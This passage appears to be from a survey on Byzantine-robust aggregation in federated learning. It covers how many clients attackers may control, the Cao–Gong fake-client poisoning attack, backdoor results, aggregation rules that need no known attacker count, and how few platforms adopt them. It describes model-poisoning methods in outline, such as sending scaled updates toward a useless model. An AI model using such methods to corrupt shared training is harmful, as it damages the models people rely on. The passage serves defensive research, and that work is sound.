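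The results for the robust rules are more convincing. Even with 1% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings under all three rules. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients manipulating their updates, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected and norm bounding lost less than 5%. Norm bounding takes about as much computation as averaging, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million pairs for 5,000 workers. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore conclude that simple defences are enough.

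This comparison favoured the more elaborate rules, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, because they were given the actual number of malicious clients in each round. A real server does not have this number, and norm bounding does not need it. Even with this advantage, the trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm bounding when 10% of clients were malicious on FEMNIST.

### Replies to the low estimates

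Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems keep out false clients. If an attacker managed to run millions of fake accounts, they argue, the operator should fix that problem before using federated learning at all. Cao and Gong attack this assumption directly. Their false clients have no data and know only the current parameters w, which the server sends them. The attacker picks a useless model w′, for example one with random parameters, and every false client sends

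λ(w′ − w)

with a large factor λ. The pull has the same target in every round, so its effects add up. With 10% false clients, the attack lowered accuracy on Purchase by 32% under the trimmed mean, even though the server dropped exactly as many values at each end as there were false clients. A correct f was therefore not enough. Cao and Gong also object to calling averaging robust because the server rarely draws a malicious client, since one drawn near the end of training can still do great damage.

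Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, try to reconcile the two positions. For systems that check their clients, such as Gboard and Apple's Siri, they consider it realistic to assume that fewer than 1% of devices are hacked. In applications on less secure platforms, more than 10% of clients may be fake. They also describe an attack between these extremes, in which the attacker hacks a few real devices and trains an image generator on their data. The fake clients can then use the generated data to construct more damaging updates.

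Other estimates vary widely. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) treats up to 5% of clients as realistic for data poisoning and 1% for manipulated updates, which are respectively 50 and 100 times the limits of Shejwalkar and colleagues. *XFED* (2026) argues that attackers could more realistically gain a significant share of clients through malware than through false clients. Researchers often test with even higher percentages. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences, and it calls 20% malicious clients a common benchmark and uses that figure in its own tests. It also found that about 30% of the papers tested only on MNIST and 40% used simple attacks, so a test with a high share of attackers is not necessarily hard.

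Shejwalkar and colleagues also left out backdoors, which affect only selected inputs and so need not lower overall accuracy. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested six backdoor attacks on averaging, with 1% to 10% of 100 clients malicious and ten clients drawn at random each round. Here, attacks that had looked almost uniformly strong became unstable, and several largely failed on a dataset of hospital records. Random sampling limited the backdoors but did not prevent them, since several attacks still often succeeded on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets.

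### What rules assume instead of f

Some rules, such as the median, don't need a value for f. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 without attackers, the median reached 84.2% accuracy, against 86.6% for averaging. Mozaffari and colleagues place norm bounding in the same category, but its threshold τ has to be guessed just as f does. With the seven values of the earlier example, the output is 1.16 for τ = 1.5 and 2.16 for τ = 5. A threshold of 1 gives 0.94 because it also shortens honest values. The right threshold also changes during training as the honest gradients shrink.

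The server can also average all the vectors within a certain distance of a central one. In the same example, averaging the values within 0.5 of the median gives the honest mean, 1.03, whether or not the two Byzantine workers are present. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) analyses a filter of this kind and sets the distance from a bound on the noise. With high probability, the part of the error that Byzantine workers cause is proportional to δ, although the distance does not depend on δ. The server therefore doesn't need to know the number of attackers, but it does need to know how noisy honest gradients are. Alistarh and colleagues use a similar threshold to remove workers, but their method needs the same workers to return in every round.

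The term "agnostic" can be misleading here. In *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient* (2023), for instance, an agnostic aggregator does not need to know the noise level, but it may still need a limit on the number of Byzantine workers.

FoolsGold, the defence proposed in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, gives clients less weight if their contributions resemble each other. It assumes that false clients with a common goal send similar updates, while honest clients send different ones because their data differ. The method requires no limit on the number of false clients, but it also reduces the influence of honest clients with similar data. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a finding that it greatly reduces accuracy. FoolsGold may also be less able to detect the attack in *XFED*, because each hacked client constructs its malicious update independently.

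Other rules limit each worker's influence to something like a single vote. In one, workers send only the sign of each gradient component and the server takes the majority. In another, called RSA, a penalty keeps every worker's copy of the model close to the server's. Neither rule requires f, and Bouhata and colleagues report that RSA's error depends on the actual number of Byzantine workers. But in Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison, both rules reached only about 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

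A server with some trusted data can work without an honest majority. Khan and colleagues describe FLTrust, in which the server computes its own update on a small dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates are similar to it. Zeno scores gradients by how much they reduce the loss on data that the server holds. According to Bouhata and colleagues, it needs only one honest worker, but the server must still choose how many low-scoring gradients to discard. In federated learning, even a small dataset may be hard to obtain, because the data stay with the users. If the server's data are unrepresentative, these methods will also penalise honest clients whose data differ from the server's.

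The server could instead try to estimate f during training by counting the clients that look suspicious. FLDetector, another defence in Khan and colleagues' survey, gives clients suspicion scores and removes those it identifies as malicious. Such a count would be too low if attackers kept their updates within the spread of the honest ones, as in the attacks of 2019. Mozaffari and colleagues note that the number of malicious updates can be difficult to estimate accurately.

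### What federated platforms offer

Robust rules appear to be uncommon in practice. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, wrote in 2021 that federated applications used only averaging. In 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues listed the features of 14 federated learning platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. Eleven, including those of Google, Microsoft and ByteDance, offered no robust rule. Of the other three, IBM's platform offered Krum, while Alibaba's FedScope and the academic platform Flower offered Krum and Bulyan.

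The list shows which rules the software supports, but operators can add others or leave built-in ones switched off. Chen, Zhao and colleagues attribute the low adoption to complexity, added computation and the need for extra infrastructure. Privacy protection is probably another obstacle. Seven of the 14 platforms offer secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the combined update to the server. Krum and the median require comparing individual updates, which the server cannot do when secure aggregation is on.

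An operator who uses Krum or Bulyan still has to guess f, the number of Byzantine workers to tolerate. Bulyan is particularly restrictive because it requires n ≥ 4f + 3, which allows at most four Byzantine workers out of 20. If 10% of a large population were malicious, a random sample of 20 workers would exceed that limit in about 4% of rounds.
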